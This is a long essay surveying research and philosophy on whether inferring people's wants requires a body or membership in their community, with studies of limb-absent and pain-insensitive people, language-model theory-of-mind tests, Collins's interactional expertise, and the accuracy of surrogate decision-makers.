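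In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016), Vannuscorps and Caramazza reported eight experiments with people born with absent or severely shortened upper limbs. Despite some variability, these participants perceived, predicted and understood arm actions as efficiently as other people. They also made the same error of seeing a moving arm slightly ahead of its real position, except where that would put it in an awkward posture. Researchers had treated this error as a sign of motor simulation.

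The 2023 study compared eight such people, five of whom had taken part in the earlier research, with 27 controls. In one task, an actress mimed actions such as playing the guitar, and participants watched longer and longer clips of each action until they could name it. In another, they saw point-light displays, in which 12 moving dots marked an actor's head and main joints. Half the displays showed arm actions such as fishing, and the rest actions such as walking backwards. Finally, participants saw ordinary videos of the same arm actions.

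| Task | Born without upper limbs | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Steps needed to recognise mimed arm actions (median) | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Arm actions recognised from dots, out of 20 (median) | 10 | 14 |
| Other actions recognised from dots, out of 20 (median) | 18 | 17 |
| The same arm actions in ordinary video, out of 20 (mean) | 19.9 | 19.5 |

The medians for the dots leave out one person who also had no legs and who did worse than controls with both kinds of action. The others had trouble only with arm actions shown as dots. In their earlier work with five participants, Vannuscorps and Caramazza had concluded from two people without this difficulty that vision alone was enough even for these displays. They changed their minds after studying the larger group.

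They now think that people normally recognise an action by matching what they see to a stored description, and fall back on covert imitation when the match fails. Imitation could keep an unclear movement in memory for longer, or remind observers of one of their own actions. They compare it to lip-reading, which helps people follow speech when listening is difficult but isn't necessary for hearing.

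This is persuasive, though it rests on eight people. Four of them had some form of hand or fingers, including one whose working hands were attached close to her shoulders, so "born without upper limbs" doesn't mean they had no experience of handling things. People may also compensate for a missing limb by becoming unusually good at watching. Vannuscorps and Caramazza consider this less likely, partly because patients such as J.R., who lost their abilities as adults, can also recognise actions normally.

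People judge what someone wants partly from their face. In *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* (2020), Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza tested 11 people with Moebius syndrome, which paralyses the face from birth. Two of them met the standard of 25 highly educated young adults on all five tests of recognising expressions, and the other nine fell short on at least one. The syndrome often affects vision too, so the paralysis may not have caused the lower scores. If the few tiny mouth and eyelid movements the two successful participants could make didn't help them, their results refute the claim that people must be able to copy expressions to recognise them well.

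### Judging pain without feeling it

Pain is more directly connected to what people want than hand movements are. Danziger and colleagues (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, studied people with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition in which injuries cause little or no pain. Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self*, quotes a report of one woman with the condition who often smelled her own burning flesh before noticing that she was hurt.

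These patients rated pain about as highly as controls did when researchers described painful situations in words, and they were about as likely to see pain in facial expressions. Their ratings were clearly lower than the controls' only for videos of painful events in which the victim showed no visible or audible reaction. Those ratings also varied more from one patient to another. Patients with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings, but controls showed no such connection.

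Presumably the patients could judge the described situations because people often talk about what hurts. They did worse when they had to judge an injury from its appearance alone, whereas other people could remember how similar injuries had felt. A care robot would be in a similar position if it saw someone trap her finger in a drawer but heard nothing. It would have much better evidence if she said "ouch".

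A later brain-imaging study by Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron further complicates the case for simulation. *Walking a fine line* (Newton, 2013) recounts that watching others in pain activated the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex in patients as well as controls. These regions are also active when people feel pain themselves, so many researchers take their activity as a sign that observers share the other person's pain. But the patients had no such pain to reproduce, so the regions may respond to anything that seems important or distressing. According to the British Psychological Society, the patients' empathy scores correlated with activity in midline regions involved in taking another person's perspective, so they may have compensated that way.

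### Numbing the observer

Patients who have never felt pain may have developed unusual ways of understanding it. Researchers can avoid this problem by temporarily reducing ordinary people's pain and seeing whether their responses to other people's pain change too.

Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017), in *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, did this with hypnosis. An anaesthetist suggested to volunteers in a scanner that their right hand had gone numb, for instance from a long time in snow. They then tolerated heat about 1.3 degrees higher before calling it painful. They also saw photographs of hands in surgical settings, some of them being cut. In the 17 people with usable scans, the painful photographs produced weaker responses under hypnosis in the amygdala, the left anterior insula and several other regions. Responses to unusual but harmless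 pictures did not weaken, so the volunteers were probably not just drowsy.

However, the volunteers did not rate how much the hands in the pictures hurt, because the researchers worried that asking would disturb the hypnosis. Several said afterwards that the pictures had upset them less. The experiment is therefore good evidence that numbing people can dull their reactions to others' pain, but we cannot tell from it whether they judged that pain any differently.

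Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, did ask for ratings. A student posing as a doctor rubbed a gel with no active ingredient on each participant's right hand and called it a powerful anaesthetic. Participants knew that the gel on their left hand was a dummy. To strengthen the belief in the anaesthetic, the experimenters secretly turned down the electric shocks to the right hand during a trial run. The final sample was 45 people for whom the trick had worked. On a scale from 0 to 8, the difference between their ratings of painful and harmless shocks was 1.6 points smaller for the right hand than for the left.

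Participants then looked at pictures of everyday accidents. If people judged such pictures by consulting the matching part of their own body, injured right hands should have seemed less painful. The gap in ratings between painful and harmless pictures was 5.42 points for right hands and 5.38 for left hands, and the researchers found moderate evidence against the predicted reduction. Participants' own discomfort didn't drop for right hands either.

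Hartmann and colleagues also compared these participants with 38 people who had rated the same pictures online without any gel. The two groups gave similar ratings of how much the people in the pictures were hurting, but the group that had received the gel found the pictures less unpleasant. This comparison was an afterthought, and the groups differed in other ways, such as sitting at home or lying in a scanner. Still, it agrees with what the hypnotised volunteers said. Earlier studies with a placebo pill had found lower ratings of other people's pain as well as less discomfort, so the separation isn't complete. The observer's own pain seems to affect how much the sight of an injury upsets him more reliably than it affects his estimate of how much it hurts. (Whether a system that isn't upset would still help is a separate matter.)

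### When a shared body misleads

Anyone who simulates another person has to keep their own condition out of the simulation, which is hard to do. In a 2003 study, Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water, and to say whether hunger or thirst would bother the hikers more. People who had just exercised, and so were probably thirsty, chose thirst more often than people who were about to exercise. The difference seemed to come from how participants thought they would feel in the hikers' place.

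The hikers were imaginary, so nobody can say which group was right, but a lost hiker's thirst does not depend on whether the person judging it has just exercised. Participants apparently simulated the hikers, as simulation theory describes, and this made their judgements less reliable. A system that never gets thirsty couldn't make this mistake, although it would still need to learn that thirst is usually the more urgent problem.

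People do not treat everyone this way. Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth reported in 2012 that people who were cold or thirsty attributed more cold or thirst to a stranded hiker who shared their politics, but not to one with opposing views, even though political views do not affect how cold someone gets. If people simulate only those who strike them as similar, they must either understand the rest in some other way or not think very hard about how the rest feel.

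### Language models and other people's beliefs

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, whether or not people use a theory to do it. The standard test is a story about a false belief. Anna puts her sandwich in the fridge and leaves, Ben moves it to a cupboard, and the person taking the test has to say where Anna will look. To answer "the fridge", they have to keep track of what Anna believes separately from where the sandwich is.

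In a study published in 2024, Michal Kosinski gave 40 false-belief tasks to 11 language models, none of which had a body. Each task had eight versions, including some in which the character knew the truth, and a model had to get all eight right to solve the task. The oldest models solved none of the tasks, while a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children.

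Critics doubt that such scores measure the same thing in models as in children. Tomer Ullman had shown in 2023 that small changes to familiar stories could make an earlier model fail. In one story, a transparent bag labelled "chocolate" holds popcorn, but the model still said that a character looking at it would expect chocolate. It may have been following the pattern of well-known test stories and ignoring what the character could see. Kosinski's eight versions guard against some of this, but perhaps not all.

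Tests can also make models look worse than they are. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as the people at recognising false beliefs and indirect requests, but poorly at spotting a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without knowing it. It did much better when the researchers asked what the speaker probably knew instead of what the speaker knew, because it had made the right inference but had not committed to it.

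SimpleToM, a set of short stories that Yuling Gu and colleagues published in 2024, revealed a weakness more relevant to inferring wants. In one story, a tin of crisps has gone mouldy and Mary carries it to the till. GPT-4o usually inferred correctly whether a character like Mary knew about the problem. But it correctly predicted what the character would do next only 49.5% of the time, and did even worse at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable. Prompts that restated its own answer about the character's knowledge and had it reason from there raised the accuracy of its predictions to 93.5%. Without such prompts, the model often failed to apply the knowledge that a theorist would need, even when it had that knowledge.

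Companies have replaced all these models, so the low scores don't show what current ones can do, but the tests' limitations remain. A written story contains only a few facts, usually chosen because they matter, while an observer at a party has to notice that the colleague was out of the room when the cake was cut. Most of the tests also concern what people believe, and keep what they want simple and obvious. Success in them is therefore good evidence that a system can reason about beliefs without a body, but much weaker evidence that it can recognise what somebody wants from what it sees.

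It is also unclear whether a language model that passes such tests is simulating people or using a theory about them. When it continues a story about a starving woman, it uses the same machinery that produces all its other text. This resembles simulation, except that the model has never used that machinery to deal with hunger of its own. The model learned how hungry people behave from what people wrote, which sounds more like learning a theory.

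### Seeing a person in a pattern of dots

Models do much worse with point-light displays. One model saw a constellation, and Kadambi and colleagues reported in 2025 that another, Google's Gemini 2.0, failed to recognise a human figure even when the limbs were in exaggerated positions. Its successor did better, but models still performed well below humans on tests with moving dots. Kadambi and colleagues attribute people's skill to their experience of moving their own bodies.

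The results from people born without upper limbs support part of that explanation. From the dots alone, they typically recognised about four fewer arm actions out of 20 than the controls did, so experience of having arms seems to help. But they still recognised half of the arm actions and nearly all of the others. Missing arms therefore account for a modest loss in people and leave most of the gap between people and these models unexplained. The models' training is another possible cause, since people spend their lives watching others walk, while training data made up largely of text and still images contains far less movement. If that is the main reason, more training on video should close much of the gap without giving the models anything like a body. Even then, the models would recognise only that someone is walking or fishing, and would still have to work out why.

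## Whether understanding a community's values requires belonging to it

A video can show a woman lighting a candle in a stone building, but not whether she is praying, remembering her mother or waiting for the electricity to come back. An observer needs to know what people in her community do with candles to tell which. Many other wants also depend on a community. A guest at a leaving party might take cake to avoid being rude, though elsewhere taking it might be rude. An observer who understood hunger and pain perfectly could still misread her. Some philosophers have argued that the observer would need to belong to her community, or nearly belong, to read her correctly.

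### Talking lions and praying men

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it. In his view, the meaning of words depends on their speakers' form of life, and a lion's would be very different from ours. Lions do not keep mealtimes, so we would have little idea what one meant if it said it was late for dinner. Wittgenstein also wrote that a visitor to a country with entirely strange traditions may master the language and still not understand the people.

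Peter Winch applied this thought to the study of society in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). He argued that whether two people are doing the same thing depends on the standards of the practice they are engaged in. In a parable from the Gospel of Luke, one man thanks God that he is better than other people, and another asks God for mercy. Whether both are really praying is a religious question, and describing their movements will not settle it. An investigator therefore has to learn the participants' standards. Winch allowed investigators to add their own concepts, as economists do with "liquidity preference", so long as they can explain these through concepts the participants have, such as money and risk.

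A historian can learn what medieval monks counted as prayer without taking vows, so outsiders can learn at least some of a community's standards. Anyone who claims that understanding a community's values requires belonging to it would have to show that there are other standards outsiders can't learn.

### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell offered an argument of this kind in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). He was criticising philosophers who think that calling an act cruel combines two separable things, noticing some plain facts and disliking them. If they were right, someone who lacked the dislike could still learn which facts go with the word, and use it as reliably as anyone else. McDowell's argument against this has four steps:

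1. Someone who understands a value word can apply it to new cases.
2. The acts it covers need not have anything in common that an observer could pick out in neutral terms, meaning terms that ignore the concern behind the word.
3. An observer who makes no attempt to understand that concern has only neutral terms to work with.
4. Such an observer therefore can't work out how the community would apply the word to new cases.

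The second step is the controversial one. Mocking someone's stammer, leaving a dog in a hot car and describing a beach holiday at length to a prisoner are all cruel. But a vet who hurts a dog to set its leg is not cruel, and another prisoner might be grateful to hear about the beach. Pressing cake on the dieting colleague may be kind if she feels left out, and cruel if the person offering it enjoys watching her break her diet. McDowell accepts that two situations alike in every neutral respect can't differ in cruelty, but he denies that this means the cruel ones must form a group that anyone could recognise in neutral terms.

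McDowell supports this with an example from Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists he is going on in the same way. More instructions might not help, because he could misread those too. Most people write 1,002 after 1,000 because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way, and McDowell thinks they agree on how to apply words like "cruel" for a similar reason. An outsider without this shared sense would be in the pupil's position.

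Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected in 2000 that children learn such words from a limited number of examples. If the examples had nothing in common at the neutral level, it would be a mystery how anyone learned to apply the words to new cases. McDowell can reply that children share the concern behind the word and can therefore recognise which cases are alike. But a child's concern is itself a response to what she sees and hears, so some pattern, however complicated, must connect what she sees and hears to the word. The second step seems defensible only as a claim about which patterns an observer could find. This matters for machines because a network with billions of adjustable numbers can find patterns that nobody could put into words.

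### Williams's ethnographer

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams considered an ethnographer who lives with a community and learns to predict how its members will use one of their value words, without coming to hold the value herself. Similarly, an atheist who has studied a medieval village long enough could tell which jokes the villagers would have called blasphemous, including jokes nobody there ever made.

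Williams agreed with McDowell that the ethnographer can't treat the word as a peculiar way of sorting neutral facts. She has to see, at least in imagination, why it matters to the people who use it. McDowell saw no difficulty in an outsider who doesn't share a community's admiration for something. His argument concerns an outsider who doesn't try to make sense of that admiration. The two philosophers therefore disagree less than it first appears. The argument supports the claim that an outsider must understand the point of a value, but not that she must hold it or belong to the community.

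The ethnographer does start with some advantages, because she has been ashamed, kept secrets for friends and found things disgusting, and she can use these familiar reactions to understand an unfamiliar value. Grandy's principle of humanity also relies on the interpreter resembling the people she interprets. If making sense of a concern requires having concerns of one's own, her success is little evidence of what an observer without any could understand.

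A language model learns the word "cruel" from an enormous number of sentences written by people who share the concern behind it, rather than from neutral descriptions. Those people mention that the victim felt humiliated, or that the teasing was fond and everyone knew it. So if the model applies the word correctly to new cases, that doesn't show that it is the outsider McDowell thought impossible. Training may also have produced internal states that connect suffering, intention and vulnerability much as a grasp of the word's point would.

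A successful model would count against the claim that only people who hold a value can follow talk of it. It would not count against McDowell's weaker claim, because the model might have succeeded by learning the point of the word. "Insider" also seems the wrong description of such a model, since it can follow talk of cruelty without having anyone it would hate to see hurt. The informative cases are those where the usual associations of the words conflict with the point, such as an affectionate insult or a polite letter meant to wound, because a model that relied on associations alone would get them wrong.

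### Madeleine and the lion cub

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, thought that outsiders with a different kind of body faced a further obstacle. In *Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent* (1967), he argued that chairs make sense to us because of how our knees bend and what we do sitting down. He thought a lion would have no concept of a chair, because its knees bend differently and it doesn't write or go to conferences.

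The AI researcher Douglas Lenat replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985. She was blind, used a wheelchair and had been almost totally disabled from birth, but she spoke fluently after years of conversation with her carers. Lenat concluded that a computer without a human-like body could become fluent too.

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, agreed with Lenat about bodies but not about computers. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) accepts the "social embodiment thesis", that a community's language depends on the kind of bodies its members have. He rejects the "individual embodiment thesis", that each speaker needs such a body to learn the language. English has a word for chairs because most English speakers sit on them, but someone who has never sat down can learn the word from other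 speakers.

On this view, we couldn't understand Wittgenstein's lion because it belongs to a community of lions. As Collins and Evans explain in *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), a talking lion cub that grew up among people would learn to discuss chairs as we do, even though its legs aren't suited to sitting in them. Collins still thought that computers couldn't be intelligent, but his reason was that nobody could socialise them. In *Interactional Expertise and Embodiment* (2016), he describes language as at least as important to understanding as bodily practice, and often more important.

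Dreyfus and another philosopher, Evan Selinger, replied that Madeleine's body was less unusual than the argument needed, since it had, for example, a front and a back. *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007) continues the dispute. Selinger challenges Collins to explain how something with no body at all could learn any language. Collins concedes that he has shown less about the irrelevance of the body than he had thought, but adds that the body Selinger defends is only a vestige of an ordinary one. He would rather find out whether and how the ability to join a community declines as bodies become more limited. Dreyfus still thinks full understanding requires bodily engagement.

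Selinger's challenge seems fair. Madeleine could hear, and she presumably felt hunger, pain and the touch of the people who looked after her. Sacks was also writing about how she learned to use her hands at sixty, and Collins and Evans admit that his account is not a reliable test of their theory. Her case shows that someone can learn to talk about much that she can't do or see, but not that she could learn this without a body.

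Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, still holds that, in the right circumstances, a competent person from any human group can understand the culture of any other without taking part in its practices. But he now thinks there are barriers between species, and that he has to reconsider the talking lion cub. If he is right, similarity does matter, though being human may be enough.

### Knowing the talk without doing the work

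Collins calls Madeleine's kind of fluency interactional expertise. Someone who has it can discuss a practice as its practitioners do, and make practical judgements as good as theirs, even if they can't do it themselves. Collins thinks people can learn from conversation what cyclists understand about riding, even though they can't learn to ride that way. In their "strong interactional hypothesis", he and Robert Evans propose that someone who has learned only the language of a field can, in principle, become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone.

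The idea came partly from Collins's own fieldwork. Since 1972 he has studied the physicists who look for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to detect these waves with laser beams in tunnels four kilometres long. Barish said a 40-metre prototype was already quiet enough, so the extra length would supply the rest of the sensitivity needed. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a set-up the larger detector would need to have more light. It had not, and Barish agreed that a new set-up could bring new sources of noise, though he considered these a routine problem. Collins had taken his general position from a dissenting LIGO scientist, but he had to think of the question himself.

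Collins's best argument for interactional expertise is that modern work depends on it. A gravitational-wave project employs specialists in many techniques, each of whom can usually carry out only one or two. They can coordinate because they understand one another's work from talking about it. A well-informed sociologist may lack only one practical skill that any given specialist has. Collins and Evans think men and women often understand each other's lives in the same way, through conversation about experiences they can't share.

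They add that a language of this kind depends on people who do the work. If everyone in the field were a sociologist and nobody built detectors, the language would drift or die out. A system trained on text would also need a supply of writing by people who live the lives they describe.

### Imitation games

Collins and Evans adapted Alan Turing's imitation game to test for interactional expertise. In the usual version, a judge who belongs to a group questions two hidden people, another member and someone pretending to be one. If judges can't tell which is which, the pretender has learned to talk like a member.

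Collins, a sociologist, took the test posing as a gravitational-wave physicist. *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reports that he answered seven questions set by an expert. Nine physicists compared his answers with a real physicist's. Seven couldn't decide between them, and two picked Collins as the physicist. Collins (2016), *An Imitation Game concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes a later, harder test, in which a professor set eight technical questions for Collins, several kinds of physicists and other sociologists. Collins's marks compared well with those of the gravitational-wave physicists.

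The organisers had restricted the questions. In the earlier test they banned mathematics, and nobody asked personal questions, such as who had supervised the candidate's doctorate. The organisers also edited the answers to remove signs of each person's style. These rules make sense for testing whether Collins understood the physics, but they remove much of what distinguishes a member from a well-informed visitor. Collins had also spent years visiting laboratories, so he had not learned from conversation alone. Answers about detectors reveal little about what physicists want, beyond what they regard as good work.

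People who have heard a group talk all their lives without sharing its experience offer a cleaner test. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, compared colour-blind people with people who lack perfect pitch. Colour-blind people grow up hearing others talk about colour, whereas few people spend much time with those who can name a note by ear. As the theory predicts, the colour-blind participants could pass as people with normal colour vision, but judges could spot the people who were pretending to have perfect pitch.

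Collins and Evans then tested blind people and found that the strong hypothesis held, though they had expected it to fail. Blind participants were better at pretending to be sighted than sighted participants were at pretending to be blind. Both results suggest that long exposure to a group's talk matters more than the ability to share its experience.

### Crossing the street

A later study challenges part of this. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they would cross a road at traffic lights. Seven of the blind participants had been blind from birth and the other from age three, though all eight had slight sensitivity to light or movement. Each participant gave one honest account and one in which they pretended to belong to the other group. Another 221 people then judged the 32 accounts one at a time.

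The researchers measured how well judges could tell honest accounts from pretended ones with a standard statistic:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the proportion of honest accounts that a judge accepts as honest, $F$ is the proportion of pretended accounts that she wrongly accepts, and $z$ converts each proportion into a position on a bell curve. A score of zero means she can't tell honest accounts from pretended ones. The percentages in brackets are the share of accounts that a judge with that score would classify correctly if she didn't favour either answer.

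| Judges | Accounts of crossing as a blind person | Accounts of crossing as a sighted person |
|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 (68%) | 0.24 (55%) |
| 39 sighted mobility specialists | 0.68 (63%) | 0.40 (58%) |
| 136 other sighted people | 0.44 (59%) | 0.67 (63%) |

Blind judges were best at spotting sighted people pretending to be blind, and non-specialist sighted judges were best at spotting blind people pretending to be sighted. The 0.67 is the important result for Collins's theory because it means sighted judges could often recognise blind people pretending to be sighted, even though blind people hear sighted people talk every day. Only the blind judges failed to do clearly better than guessing at this task.

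Arsal and colleagues suggest that sighted people can get some idea of blindness by closing their eyes, while people born blind can't find out what it is like to see. If that were the main reason, sighted pretenders should have had the easier task, but blind judges caught them more reliably than sighted judges caught blind pretenders. Another possibility is that sighted people seldom explain how they cross a road. A blind person may hear thousands of remarks about colours and faces, and almost none about the quick look a pedestrian gives a turning car. If so, the talk that blind people hear doesn't contain what they needed to pass as sighted, and more of it wouldn't help.

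The design also made some pretenders easy to catch. Honest accounts by blind people averaged 338 words, while those by sighted people pretending to be blind averaged 184, so a judge could have done fairly well by length alone. Judges also couldn't ask follow-up questions, and everyone described the same situation. Even so, the results make it hard to believe that spending a lifetime among people is enough to learn to talk like them about everything they do.

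The results for mobility specialists, in the middle row of the table, are awkward for both sides. These specialists teach blind people to get about, and those tested had done so for 13 years on average. Yet they were not reliably better than other sighted people, mostly students, at telling blind people from people pretending to be blind. Years of professional contact evidently don't guarantee an ability to recognise members of a community, although the researchers didn't test how well the specialists themselves could pretend.

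### How physicists ignore a paper

Language models have had far more exposure to people's writing than Collins had to physicists' conversation. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that it is the wrong kind of exposure. Their main example comes from a survey in which Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor attacking the standard design of detectors. One physicist called it professionally done, but all of them recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it.

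A computer could check some of the physicists' reasons for ignoring the paper. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the paper mostly cited a small circle of like-minded people. Other reasons were harder to state. The style seemed wrong, and the paper read like a typical attack on relativity, a cause whose time had passed. Collins and Thorne think that physicists learn what to ignore mainly by talking to one another in small, closed groups. Models have no access to those conversations, much of which never reaches print.

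This is a plausible account of how physicists learn, but Collins and Thorne didn't show the paper to any model. They admit that a model might draw the same line from written sources, because fringe papers appear in different journals and few mainstream physicists cite them, but they argue that such a statistical rule would also exclude every new idea. The physicists they describe do better, since they sometimes consider a wild idea when it comes from someone they respect. That is a real difference in principle, though nobody has measured how often it leads physicists to the right decision.

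In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) gave a version of ChatGPT ten fringe papers, told it to treat them as authoritative, and asked it physics questions. Experts marked its answers at or near zero. They gave the ordinary version, GPT-5.1, between 6 and 10 out of 10 on questions about a constant that matters in atomic physics. It rejected several fringe explanations of the constant, including one based on the golden ratio. So the model rejected these ideas, as the experts did, without ever attending a physicists' meeting. The altered version shows how easily someone can change which ideas a model accepts, but it was following instructions, much as an actor plays a part.

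The researchers also asked several models to write a paper about an invented discovery, in which LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10. Only one or two models pointed out that a neutron star can't be that heavy, and none pointed out that LIGO couldn't detect such a pair. Perhaps they lacked a physicist's feel for what is possible. But the prompt presented the discovery as fact, so some may have been doing what the user asked.

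### Cars and goats after the apocalypse

Another of Collins and Thorne's tests deals directly with what people want. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three boxes. One contains a car, which she hopes to win, and the other two contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the boxes she didn't choose and shows her a goat. She should switch, because her first box has a one-in-three chance of containing the car and the remaining box has a two-in-three chance.

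In April 2025 Collins and Thorne told 20 language models that survivors of an apocalypse were playing the Monty Hall game, and asked whether the contestant should switch. All 20 recommended switching. None considered that the contestant might now prefer a goat, which gives milk, to a car she can't fill with petrol. All ten people whose answers the researchers counted raised this possibility. If she wants a goat, she should keep her first box, which has a two-in-three chance of containing one.

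The models could certainly have listed the uses of goats, so their failure resembles earlier findings that models can define dignity but fail to recognise a threat to it, or identify what a character believes but mispredict what she will do. But the comparison with people is small, and the researchers discarded four other human replies, two of them because they gave no explanation. Respondents may also have assumed that the puzzle had its usual meaning, so someone who answered "switch" may understand survivors well but have thought the apocalypse was irrelevant to the question.

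Collins and Thorne predicted that models would soon pass this test because people would write about it. They explain an earlier improvement in the same way. In 2023 ChatGPT still recommended switching when the boxes had glass doors and the contestant could see the car. Later versions got this right, and Collins and Thorne presume that people had discussed it online or developers had corrected it. But Collins then invented a version in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled that perfectly too. They call this a puzzle. It is also some evidence against their explanation, since probably nobody had written about that version before.

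### Whether training counts as socialisation

Whether a trained model is socialised depends partly on the definition. If socialisation means acquiring a community's language, habits and standards through contact with its members, learning from text resembles it in some ways, since the model picks up standards that nobody stated as rules, as children do. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), the philosopher Budding argued in 2025 that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in Martin Davies's sense, which concerns how a system's internal states are organised and what they cause. Davies himself had denied that neural networks could have it. Collins uses "tacit knowledge" differently, for something that is part of a community's practices and that people acquire by joining in, so he and Budding could both be right.

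Reading is an unusual kind of contact because a model learning to predict text never affects the people who wrote it. A child can make a remark, see her grandmother's reaction and try something else. She also meets her communities in some order, first a family, then a school, then perhaps a profession, and learns which standards apply in which. Collins and Thorne think this structure is essential. They note that after 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, Collins still lacked the general training in physics that the physicists had before they specialised. Training text mixes thousands of communities, and the model has to work out from context whose standards apply.

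Training on feedback resembles upbringing more closely than reading does, because it includes correction. But raters usually judge isolated answers for strangers, under instructions from a company, so they are more like examiners than relatives. Collins and Thorne describe such training as people inserting their own understanding into the model by hand, and they give the people the credit. One could say the same of parents, yet we still regard a well-brought-up child's manners as her own.

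The larger difference is that a member of a community can lose her standing in it. If the dieting colleague rudely refuses a slice, people may stop inviting her to things, and she will mind. A model can learn that this happens and predict that she will dislike it, which is most of what it needs to infer what she wants. Being answerable to the community might still help a model learn, because people tell newcomers about mistakes they would never bother to write down.

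Collins and Thorne imagine placing a system that handles speech among a group of experts, where it might pick up their understanding as Collins did. They consider this a promising way to study socialisation, but warn that letting models learn from uncontrolled speech in general would be dangerous. An office could try something similar on a small scale with the assistant that orders its food. After a year of messages, the assistant might have learned that people there expect cake when someone leaves. It would be less likely to have learned that nobody takes the last slice, if people enforce that rule only with a look.

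## How accurately outsiders predict what people want

Members of a community often misjudge one another. Someone who has worked in an office for ten years may know its customs and still order the wrong cake for a colleague's leaving party. An AI model's mistakes about people are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many mistakes people make about each other. Some of the best measurements of human mistakes come from medicine, because relatives often have to choose treatment for patients who can't speak for themselves.

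### Relatives who choose for patients

When a patient in the United States can no longer make decisions, doctors usually ask a surrogate, often the closest relative, to choose what the patient would have chosen. The patient can't confirm that choice, so researchers describe hypothetical illnesses to people who can still answer, ask which treatments they would want, and separately ask their surrogates to guess the answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma for months on a breathing machine, and the question is whether doctors should try to restart her heart if it stops.

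David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates correctly predicted the patient's treatment preferences 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

Other evidence on discussion is mixed. *I Wish I Knew*, on older couples, cites findings that people who have discussed what their partner wants are less likely to say they don't know, but not clearly more likely to be right. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a study of 50 pairs in which prior discussion was associated with 29% higher accuracy, and another in which surrogates predicted more accurately if they had just listened to the patient talk about her values. Across the studies it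 lists, accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

These percentages can flatter surrogates. Another paper called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes 200 pairs who considered what to do after a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger could have beaten the surrogates by answering "yes" for everyone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

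$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate we would expect if we paired surrogates' answers with patients at random. Both groups said "yes" 97.5% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951, and kappa is only 0.18. When the choice was between the drug and a clinical trial whose design changes as results come in, kappa was −0.02, so surrogates agreed with their own relatives no more often than random pairing would predict.

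Surrogates err partly because they bring in their own wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. Some errors may also occur because the partners differ in how much risk they will accept. A wife who would try any treatment with a small chance of success may know her husband's values well and still choose an operation he would refuse.

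### Imagining someone's view and asking for it

People often try to understand someone better by putting themselves in that person's place. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) surveyed 336 people for *Perspective Mistaking*, and 68% expected this to make judgements more accurate. The researchers then ran 24 experiments in which they told only some participants to put themselves in the other person's place. Participants had to recognise emotions from faces and postures, spot fake smiles and lies, or predict a partner's or stranger's tastes.

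Instructing people to imagine the other person's view did not consistently make them more accurate. In the nine experiments on preferences and opinions, people who followed the instruction made slightly larger errors, by about 0.16 standard deviations, while two other measures of accuracy showed no reliable difference. However, people in the comparison groups could use any strategy, and many probably imagined the other person's view without being told to. The experiments therefore show that trying harder to simulate people doesn't help, but they don't show that simulation is useless.

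One of these experiments also shows how little people can infer about strangers. Participants predicted how another person would respond to statements such as "I would like to spend a year in London or Paris". When they received no special instructions, their predictions for their romantic partners had an average correlation of 0.33 with the partners' real answers. For strangers the average was 0.07, although the researchers had recruited everyone from the same community.

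In the last experiment, 104 people predicted their partner's answers to 20 such statements on a seven-point scale. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in the partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent the five minutes asking what the partner thought about all or half of the statements.

| What people did first | Average error, in points | Answers exactly right, out of 20 |
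|---|---|---|
| nothing in particular | 1.46 | 4.9 |
| imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 |
| asked about half the statements (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 |
| asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 |

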